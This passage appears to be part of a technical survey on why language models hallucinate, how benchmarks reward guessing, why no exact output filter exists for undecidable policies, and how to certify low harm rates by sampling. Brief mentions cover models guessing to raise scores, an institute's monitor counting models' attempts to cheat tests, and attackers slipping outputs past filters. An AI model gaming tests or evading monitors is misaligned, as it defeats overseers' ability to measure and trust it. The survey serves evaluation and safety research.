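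Even where harmful responses outnumber acceptable ones, the bound is high only if the model cannot distinguish them. Harmful text often has recognizable features, and in those cases the theorem does not imply that a good model must produce it. The difficult cases may be those where harm depends on who is asking, such as a question about a lethal dose, which may come from a nurse or a poisoner. Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on context beyond the prompt and the response, so their theorem does not cover these cases.

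The assumption of error-free training data also matters more for harm than for falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues expect flawed data to produce even higher error rates. Their proof supports a weaker claim that they do not state. If a share $\eta$ of the training text is undesired and the test takes its valid strings from the rest, the same steps give a bound at most $\eta$ below the original. For example, if 1% of the text is false, a bound of 20% falls to no less than 19%.

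For harmful content, flawed data may be the main cause of errors. If one in 10,000 training texts is harmful, a model that matches the data's distribution exactly will produce harmful text in one of every 10,000 outputs on average, no matter how well it can recognize such text. A developer can reduce this imitation by filtering the data.

Some researchers define a hallucination as an output with no basis in the training data, rather than as a falsehood. If the training data contain no errors, every falsehood is a hallucination under both definitions. But if the data contain a popular myth, a model that repeats the myth is wrong but is not hallucinating under the first definition.

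### A model that sees only two words

A model may also judge badly because it is too simple for the task. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give such a model two prompts, each half of the time:

- "She lost it and was completely out of"
- "He lost it and was completely out of"

The possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind", and only the one that matches the pronoun in the prompt is valid. The model uses only the words "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability $a$ after either prompt. Its error rate is $1-a$ when "her mind" is valid and $a$ when "his mind" is valid, so the average over the two prompts is 1/2 for every $a$. More training data cannot change this, but a model that uses more of the preceding words can avoid the error.

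The main theorem is useless here, because each prompt has one valid and one undesired response and the ratio is therefore 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions with $C$ choices, of which exactly one is correct, and no option to abstain:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) \times \text{lowest possible misclassification rate}.$$

The lowest rate is the best that any model of the given type can achieve, with any threshold. The bound contains no calibration gap. To prove it, choose the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so that a response with probability 70% has a 70% chance of the label "valid". On average, the classifier then rejects the correct response as often as the model errs, and accepts a random wrong one $C-1$ times less often. Each kind of response makes up half of the test, so the average misclassification rate is

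$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\right),$$

and at least one threshold does no worse than average. For the trigram model, $C = 2$ and the lowest misclassification rate is 1/2, so the bound is again 1/2.

Newer models can have similar limitations. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues suspect that V3 failed because it was the poorer model for this task, not because it lacked the right data.

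Computational limits can have the same effect. Suppose every prompt asks the model to decrypt a secret message, and the source always gives the right answer. Without the key, no efficient classifier can distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. An efficient, well-calibrated model must then give a wrong answer almost every time.

### Did the paper prove that hallucination is unavoidable?

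OpenAI's summary of the paper lists the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions, and Kalai and colleagues explain there that models can abstain when they are uncertain. But many readers took the paper as proof that language models will always hallucinate. Ha (2025), in *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, described hallucinations as a challenge that "will never be completely eliminated" and presented this as OpenAI's view.

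According to the same summary, accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. This does not make wrong answers inevitable, since the model can abstain whenever it does not give a correct answer.

The theorem gives a high error rate only when the calibration gap is small, and only for material that the model cannot judge. Pretraining encourages a small gap but does not guarantee one. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have been pretrained but not trained further, and even this claim is somewhat too strong. By the same theorem, a model that never errs on material it cannot judge must have a large gap, which further training can produce by teaching the model to abstain more often than its source does.

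### Why guessing survives further training

Further training is supposed to remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess therefore scores better on average than abstaining if it has any chance of being right, even 1 in 365. A developer who chooses between model versions by test score will tend to keep the one that guesses.

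The remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$ below 1, and "I don't know" still scores 0. If the model's answer has probability $c$ of being right, its expected score is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $c > t$, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 points for 75%, which does not fit its own formula.) A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

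Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. If a model's confidence in its answers to three questions is 95%, 60% and 30%, it should give all three answers at a threshold of 0, two at 50% and one at 90%. Without a stated threshold, it is unclear how cautious the model should be, and the best model under one penalty may be worse than another under a different penalty. With a stated threshold, the same model can be best at every setting by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold, which the researchers call behavioural calibration. An auditor can check this by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for numerical probabilities.

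Scores that OpenAI published on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the penalty matters. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. An older model, o4-mini, abstained on only 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. These results give the following scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold | Penalty per error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
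|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older model scores higher under right-or-wrong grading, but a penalty of just 0.05 points per error reverses the ranking. The newer model, though more cautious, still guesses too often for a 50% threshold, since only 46% of its answers are correct. But neither model's instructions mentioned these penalties, and a behaviourally calibrated model would have answered fewer questions if told about them.

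The 2026 *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests how instructions affect four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without stated penalties. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the article's code, every condition uses the same questions and the standard SimpleQA grading prompt, and only the instructions about abstaining differ. Because each model's knowledge also stays the same, a change in how often it abstains must come from the instructions or from chance. With this many questions, the margin of error for any one percentage is at most about 1.5 points. But the experiment can show only how finished models respond to a stated rule. To find out whether right-or-wrong grading made them guess in the first place, researchers would have to train similar models under different scoring rules.

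### What the benchmarks reward

The case against current tests rests partly on the June 2025 survey mentioned earlier, which found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues took eight of the ten from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields.

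The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to grade responses to real users from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, based on the confidence a model outputs with each answer. Calibration error does not measure hallucination, because a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has an error of zero.

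The survey covers only the most prominent tests. HELM as a whole includes hundreds, some of which accept "I don't know" as the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that those tests have little influence when the best-known scores reward guessing. Their argument about grading shows only what a model should do to maximise such a score. The survey cannot show whether developers train for these scores closely enough to explain their models' errors.

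At least one prominent leaderboard now penalises guessing. In 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that the October 2026 version of its main index gives 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to "non-hallucination".

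These weights discourage guessing more than they may seem to. Suppose non-hallucination is the share of abstentions among questions a model does not answer correctly, and a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. If it attempts one of the questions it skipped, a correct answer adds about 0.05 points to the index and a wrong one subtracts 0.1. Attempting the question is worthwhile only if the model has more than about a two in three chance of being right. But this test makes up only 15% of the index, and the rest includes a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam.

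### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience also measures guessing directly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly, including those where it abstains. A model that always guesses scores 100%, and one that abstains whenever it would be wrong scores 0%. In the SimpleQA results above, this rate is 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

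The figures for late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | 50% |
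| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

One language model achieves a rate of 4% on this test, so no law that applies to all language models can force a rate of 59%. Most of the guessing by the models at the top of the table must therefore have other causes, such as how their developers trained them. This is consistent with the is-it-valid theorem, because all five models have had further training and may not be well calibrated in the theorem's sense.

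The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the questions a model cannot answer differ from model to model. A model with more knowledge may have some misleading information about the questions it still cannot answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to work out how confident to be. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

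But a model can know a lot and still have a low rate. When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it first on AA-Omniscience, with a rate of 11%. In November, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, but it guessed more than five times as often as Carbon when it did not know the answer.

The rate also differs from the chance that a user receives a wrong answer. A model that answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the others gives about 21 wrong answers, as does a model that answers 25 correctly and guesses on 28% of the others.

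Other measures with the same name produce very different figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the company changed this to 2% within hours and lowered an earlier model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. A promise to keep the hallucination rate below 5% therefore means little unless the developer specifies the questions, the grading method and whether correct answers and abstentions count in the total.

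## What no computable model or filter can do

Computability theory studies which problems a program can solve with unlimited time and memory. Researchers have used it to argue that every language model must hallucinate, and that no filter can block all harmful outputs without also blocking harmless ones. The theorems behind these claims hold under narrower conditions than the claims suggest, and they give no error rates.

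### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that gives one answer to every prompt. It assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct answer and counts any other answer as a hallucination. The truth is then a function from prompts to answers. Given a list of models, the paper constructs such a function for which every model on the list answers infinitely many prompts incorrectly.

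To do this, number the prompts and the models 1, 2, 3 and so on. For prompt $i$, look at the answers of the first $i$ models and make some other answer the correct one. In this example, the answers are whole numbers, and the correct answer is the smallest one that none of the first $i$ models gives:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
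| Model 2: the prompt's number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model 3: 1 if the number is odd, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 4: the number squared | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Models 2, 3 and 4 get prompt 1 right, because the construction uses only model 1 at that point. But model $k$ is wrong on prompt $k$ and on every later prompt. The name "diagonal argument" comes from a simpler version that changes only the entries on the table's diagonal, which is enough to make every model err at least once.

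If the only possible answers are yes and no, the first few models may already give both. The argument still works if the list repeats every model infinitely often and the correct answer to prompt $i$ is the opposite of the $i$-th model's answer.

Training does not let a model avoid this result. Xu and colleagues treat each stage of training as a separate model, so the list includes the untrained model, the model after one example, and so on. The trained versions depend on the correct answers in their training data. The construction avoids circularity by placing a version trained on the first $j$ prompts late enough in the list that the answers to those prompts are already fixed.

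### Which models the list can contain

If the list includes all computable models, the resulting truth cannot be computable, because otherwise some model on the list would compute it and never err. Suzuki and colleagues prove this version of the theorem.

Xu and colleagues require the truth to be computable, so they need a list of models that a program can generate. One such list contains all models that run in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length. They say this includes all current language models. For this list, there is a computable truth that no model on the list can compute. They also prove that every computable model has a computable truth that it gets wrong infinitely often. This truth may differ from model to model.

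One example uses rankings, such as a list of films from best to worst. For every model, there is a ranking whose next two items the model compares wrongly after training on the earlier ones. An opponent can construct this ranking by running the model and placing each new pair in the opposite order to the model's answer. If a coin toss decided the order instead, the model would be right about half the time.

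Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes from the diagonal argument that hallucination-free models are impossible, though it notes that the truth must lie outside the listed models. But as with the toy theorem about the running family, the truth on which a model fails may not be the actual one.

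### Refusals and other acceptable answers

Xu and colleagues also name specific tasks that take too long for polynomial-time models. For example, there are about a trillion 40-letter strings that contain only the letters a and b. A model that declines to list them all when asked hallucinates under their definition, because the complete list is the only correct answer.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that several answers can be right and that "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong. Bowen Xu also points out that real prompts and answers have limited length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a model could in theory memorise an acceptable answer to each.

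The diagonal argument fails if refusing is always acceptable, because a model can then refuse every question. Refusals are harmless, so the argument does not show that a model must produce harmful content. But Xu and colleagues point out that any answer a model gives to a question outside its training data is wrong under some possible ground truth.

Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every statement that a standard set of axioms for arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement it can refute, even if the program may abstain on the rest. A program could give all these answers by searching through all possible proofs, but it would search forever on statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. A model that always responds and never errs must therefore abstain on some questions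 that a long enough search would settle. This is a worst-case result about coverage and gives no error rate.

### Infinitely many errors with negligible probability

Suzuki and colleagues reply to the diagonal argument with a theorem about the average error rate. It covers every truth, computable or not, as long as each prompt has at least one acceptable answer. They prove that a training method can bring the error rate below any chosen level above zero, with as high a probability as desired, under three conditions:

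- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in use.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There is enough training data.

The method memorises the training data. If a prompt appears in that data, the model returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty one.

Suppose each prompt is a string of 0s and 1s. It has length $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, and all $2^k$ strings of that length are equally likely, so each has probability $4^{-k}$. A given prompt of length $k$ is missing from $m$ training examples with probability $(1-4^{-k})^m$. If the empty answer is always wrong, the expected error rate is

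$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}\,(1-4^{-k})^m \approx \frac{1.28}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

| Training examples | Length from which most prompts are missing | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 11 | 0.13% |
| 100 million | 14 | 0.013% |

Quadrupling the data lets the model learn about one more digit and halves the error rate. With any finite amount of data, the model still errs on infinitely many prompts, as it must for the worst-case ground truth by the diagonal argument, but the probability of encountering such a prompt tends to zero as the data grows.

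A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ different five-token prompts. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the truth, any method may need an amount of data that grows exponentially with prompt length. They do not conclude that real models need this much data, because real language has patterns that a model can learn.

To choose the amount of data in advance, a developer also needs a guarantee that very long prompts are rare. Without one, for any method and any number of examples, there is a ground truth and a distribution of prompts for which the expected error rate is at least 50%.

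Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. Bowen Xu agrees that errors can become rare when prompts in use resemble the training data, but argues that this condition fails in an open-ended world. It also fails when an attacker chooses the prompts. In the example, an attacker who sends only very long prompts gets a wrong answer almost every time, even after the model has trained on 100 million examples. Suzuki and colleagues' reply therefore supports a guarantee about the average error rate but not about every prompt.

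### When an exact filter exists

A developer may instead accept that the model makes errors and place a filter between it and the user. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) determines when such a filter can be perfect. A policy is a set $B$ of forbidden strings, and all other strings are permitted. A filter is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. The filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, since a filter can block everything or pass everything.

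A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Detectors that learn from examples must infer which strings are valid. Here the filter's designer knows the definition of $B$ from the start, so the only question is whether a program can apply it.

Suppose a model can produce any string, given the right prompt and sequence of random choices. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact filter then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, and that otherwise every filter errs on infinitely many strings.

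One direction is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. For the other direction, suppose an exact filter exists. The following procedure then decides whether a string $w$ is forbidden:

1. Try all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces $w$. This search always ends, because the model can produce any string.
2. Give the filter that prompt together with $w$.
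3. Answer "forbidden" if the filter blocks $w$ and "permitted" if it passes $w$.

Suppose the policy is undecidable, but this procedure, with some imperfect filter, gives the wrong answer for only finitely many strings. Another program could store the correct answers for those strings and use the procedure for all others. This program would decide the policy, which is impossible, so the filter must err on infinitely many strings. The contradiction only requires that such a program exists, even if nobody knows which answers to store.

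If the filter blocks every forbidden string, it also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and if it passes every permitted string, it also passes infinitely many forbidden ones. Using another language model as the filter or adding randomness does not avoid these errors. Under an undecidable policy, any randomised filter that always reaches a verdict is wrong with probability at least 50% on some output.

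### Banned phrases and programs that delete files

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy. If a company wants its chatbot never to mention the names of three secret projects, a filter can search each output for those names and block exactly the outputs that contain one. Such rules can also include a little context, such as forbidding a word unless a particular second word follows it. Even with an exact filter, the policy may be inadequate, because the chatbot could still describe a secret project without naming it.

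Checking a filter is also harder than building one. If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, as this list does, no algorithm can always determine from a filter's code whether it blocks all of them. An auditor can still prove that particular filters do.

Policies about what a program does when it runs are usually undecidable. Suppose a model writes code, and the policy forbids any program that would delete a file. The model could write a program that checks even numbers from 4 upward until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, and then deletes a file. The policy forbids this program if and only if such a number exists, so an exact filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

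The same trick works with any program $P$ in place of the search. The new program first simulates $P$ without letting it touch any files, then deletes a file if $P$ stops. The policy forbids the new program exactly if $P$ stops, so an exact filter would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. If a program deletes a file, running it for long enough will confirm this, but for some harmless programs no amount of running will confirm that they never delete one.

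*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) had already linked filters to undecidability through Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Amer and colleagues apply the idea to the actions a program takes while running. They add the exact condition for a perfect filter and the result about infinitely many errors. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no robust set of guardrails exists.

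Truth can be undecidable too. By Gödel's theorem, no program can list exactly the true statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication. Any model that outputs only true statements of this kind must therefore leave out infinitely many true ones. This limit resembles the trade-off between validity and breadth, but more examples cannot remove it, because it holds even for a designer who knows exactly what "true" means. An algorithm can decide whether statements that involve only addition are true, although it may take an extremely long time.

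Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that would lead a reader to do harm. But they assume the reader can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so the theorem is not about persuading people.

### Bounded outputs and interceptable actions

A real model has a maximum output length, so it can produce only finitely many forbidden outputs. A table that lists them all gives an exact filter. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledged that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to systems with limited inputs, outputs and memory.

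However, a table can exist without anyone being able to write it. There are about $10^{198}$ strings of 100 ordinary keyboard characters, and the correct entry for even a short program may depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters can be impossible even where exact but slow ones exist.

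Restricting the programs can also help. If a filter can compute a limit on each program's running time from its text, it can run the program for that long in a safe environment and see whether it deletes a file. The policy can include a time limit instead. For example, a filter can exactly enforce a ban on programs that delete a file within their first million steps.

A more practical alternative is to control a program's actions while it runs. A monitor can let the program search for its even number and stop it just before it deletes a file, without having to predict whether it ever will. This prevents every deletion and doesn't interfere with programs that leave files alone. Amer and colleagues prove that such an exact monitor exists for any fixed list of harmful actions, provided the monitor sees every action and can stop it in time.

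Monitoring actions works less well when the harm lies in the text itself. If the harmful action is giving a user a forbidden document, the monitor must judge the document before delivery, just as a filter must. If the policy on documents is undecidable, no exact monitor exists.

### Why no average error rate follows

Amer and colleagues state that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on a filter's average error rate. As with the diagonal argument, infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people have correctly judged a million strings that make up 99.9% of a model's outputs. A filter that passes the permitted ones and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of outputs.

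Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy, every distribution of outputs and every error rate above zero. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can build the filter from every finite set of strings, because the algorithm would have to judge the strings correctly itself.

A low average error rate in ordinary use does not protect against attackers if the filter lets some forbidden outputs through. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the filter half the time. Then at least one use in 2,000 produces a forbidden output, however accurate the filter is for everyone else.

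Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use covered and the kind of attacker assumed. Their theorem cannot show whether a particular filter meets that standard, so someone has to measure the filter's error rate, for instance by sampling.

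## Certifying a low error rate by sampling

Suppose a developer wants to make the average promise from the opening section, that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a model's outputs in ordinary use are undesired. The obvious test is to draw prompts at random from that use, collect one output for each and have a grader label it acceptable or undesired. How many outputs must the grader label before the developer can make the promise?

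### Three divided by the error rate

If the true error rate is $p$, all $n$ outputs in the sample are acceptable with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, a model with a rate of $\varepsilon$ or more must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

The 3 is $\ln 20$, rounded up. The last column of this table is based on OpenAI's September 2026 figure of 1.2 billion weekly users and the assumption that each asks one question a week.

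| Rate to certify | Samples needed, all acceptable | Undesired outputs a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 120,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,200 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 1 |

A person who checks one output a minute would need about 25 working years for 3 million.

Public safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on that test, its harm rate on such prompts is at most 0.14%, with 95% confidence. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a model with a 0.1% harm rate has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output.

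The 95% confidence level describes the test, not any particular model. A model with a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each test, so a developer who repeats the test with fresh samples has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A certificate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the failed attempts.

### Why no sampling test does much better

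Model A never produces an undesired output. Model B behaves like A, except that it produces one with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. A sample can distinguish B from A only if it contains one of those undesired outputs.

Suppose a test passes A with probability $a$. It then passes B with probability at least $a(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If that has to be 5% or less,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(20a)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(20a)}{\varepsilon}.$$

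A test that always passes the perfect model needs about $3/\varepsilon$ samples. Even a test that rejects the perfect model half the time needs about $2.3/\varepsilon$. More sophisticated statistics cannot reduce these numbers, because the samples contain no further information.

Choosing the prompts carefully doesn't help either, unless the tester has some idea where the errors are. If B errs on a random one in a million prompts, any prompt the tester picks has about a one in a million chance of revealing an error.

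### Allowing some failures

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of $\varepsilon/3$ gets through $3/\varepsilon$ samples without an error only 37% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a true error rate below about $\varepsilon/58$.

Clopper–Pearson intervals, introduced in 1934, handle any number of failures. If $k$ of $n$ outputs are undesired, the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

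$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

When $k=0$, this is the earlier formula. The lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have a 5% probability. A two-sided interval usually allows 2.5% on each side, which gives 95% confidence overall.

According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), certifying a 99% success rate takes 299 trials without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 1.6%, and a test that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials. A test that tolerates ten failures needs about $17/\varepsilon$ samples, but it passes a model with a true rate of $\varepsilon/3$ about 97% of the time.

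Developers also have to count the outcome whose rate they want to bound. Kaur discusses a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude 2 a set of 328 harmful prompts and found a response worse than a standard refusal for four of them. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so the interval does not cover the chance that a single response is harmful, which is what matters to a user.

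The formula also assumes independent samples. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and such prompts tend to fail together. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 294 independent ones under Kaur's correction.

### Mistakes by the grader

At these sample sizes the grader is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose it flags a share $f$ of acceptable outputs and misses a share $m$ of undesired ones. If the model's error rate is $p$, the share of flagged outputs is

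$$(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the grader misses a fraction $m = 20\%$ of undesired outputs, and the developer knows only that its false-alarm rate $f$ is between 0 and 1%. If the grader flags 1% of outputs, the model may be perfect and every flag a false alarm, or there may be no false alarms and the model's error rate is 1.25%. More samples cannot settle which is true, so the developer cannot certify an error rate below 1.25%. In general, the lowest error rate the developer can certify for a perfect model is the grader's false-alarm rate on that model divided by $1-m$, unless the developer can measure the false-alarm rate separately.

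Rechecking every flagged output with a more reliable method can remove this floor, which takes about 30,000 checks for 3 million outputs. Missed errors are harder to correct because nobody rechecks unflagged outputs. If the developer knows that the grader misses at most 20% of errors, taking 25% more samples compensates for the missed errors. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) obtains such a limit by applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to malicious examples with known labels. For instance, if a grader misses 5 out of 100 such examples, its miss rate is at most about 10%, with 95% confidence.

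This works only if the labelled examples resemble the model's actual errors. If one output in 10,000 contains a kind of falsehood that the grader never recognises, the test will not detect it, however many outputs are sampled. To rule out an error of this kind at that rate, people would have to check about 30,000 of the outputs that the grader passed, because the $3/\varepsilon$ rule also applies to human checking.

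The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to count attempts by models to cheat in its tests. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

### A certain lower bound for one prompt

When a sample contains no failures, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is zero, however many outputs the grader has inspected. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) obtains a positive lower bound for a given prompt by searching for harmful responses instead of waiting for one to occur.

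A model's possible responses form a tree of tokens, and the probability of a branch is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its response with "Sure" and then a 2% chance of continuing with a particular harmful sentence, that branch adds 0.002% to the total probability of harm. Adding up separate harmful branches gives a lower bound on the total. The bound is certain because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities rather than estimated from a random sample.

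The search works as follows:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, and take the average difference as a "harmful direction".
2. Extend the partial response that scores best on a combination of its probability and its similarity to that direction.
3. If the grader labels a partial response harmful, add its probability to the bound and stop extending it, since nothing that follows can make it harmless.

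The direction only guides the search. If it is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches, but the bound stays correct.

Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on Phi-4 and two small Llama models. The results are for a budget of 1,000 tokens, with each token sampled from the 20 most likely. The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, was 1.

| Subject of the prompt | Model | Certain lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
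|---|---|---|---|
| Nitroglycerin for peaceful use | Phi-4 | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 28% |
| Nitroglycerin for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5% |
| Breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 9% |
| Robbing a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 12% |

Sampling found no harmful response in any of these cases. The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 69 complete responses.

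The bound for the bomb prompt disproves the claim that the model never gives a harmful response to it, but not the claim that it does so at most once in a million responses. A lower bound cannot confirm that a model is safe. The bound for the bomb prompt also applies only to that prompt and one setting. At a temperature of 0.2, the bound for the same prompt is about $4 \times 10^{-19}$.

"Certain" also means certain according to the grader. For the first three prompts, the grader was a list of forbidden terms. One response graded as harmful lists glyceryl trinitrate as an ingredient of nitroglycerin, but the two are the same substance.

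### Estimating rates too low to sample

The $3/\varepsilon$ limit applies to tests that use only outputs. Other methods need fewer samples because they also use the model's probabilities or internal activations, or assume that rare errors resemble more common ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful responses much more likely, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change by weighting each response:

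$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(r_i)}{q(r_i)}\,h(r_i).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of response $r_i$ under the original and the altered model, and $h$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. If half the altered model's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the estimate is $0.5/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000. With five open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities of this size.

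The altered model must be reasonably likely to produce every important kind of harm that the original can. If it almost never produces one of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error cannot be detected from the sample. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually cannot use it.

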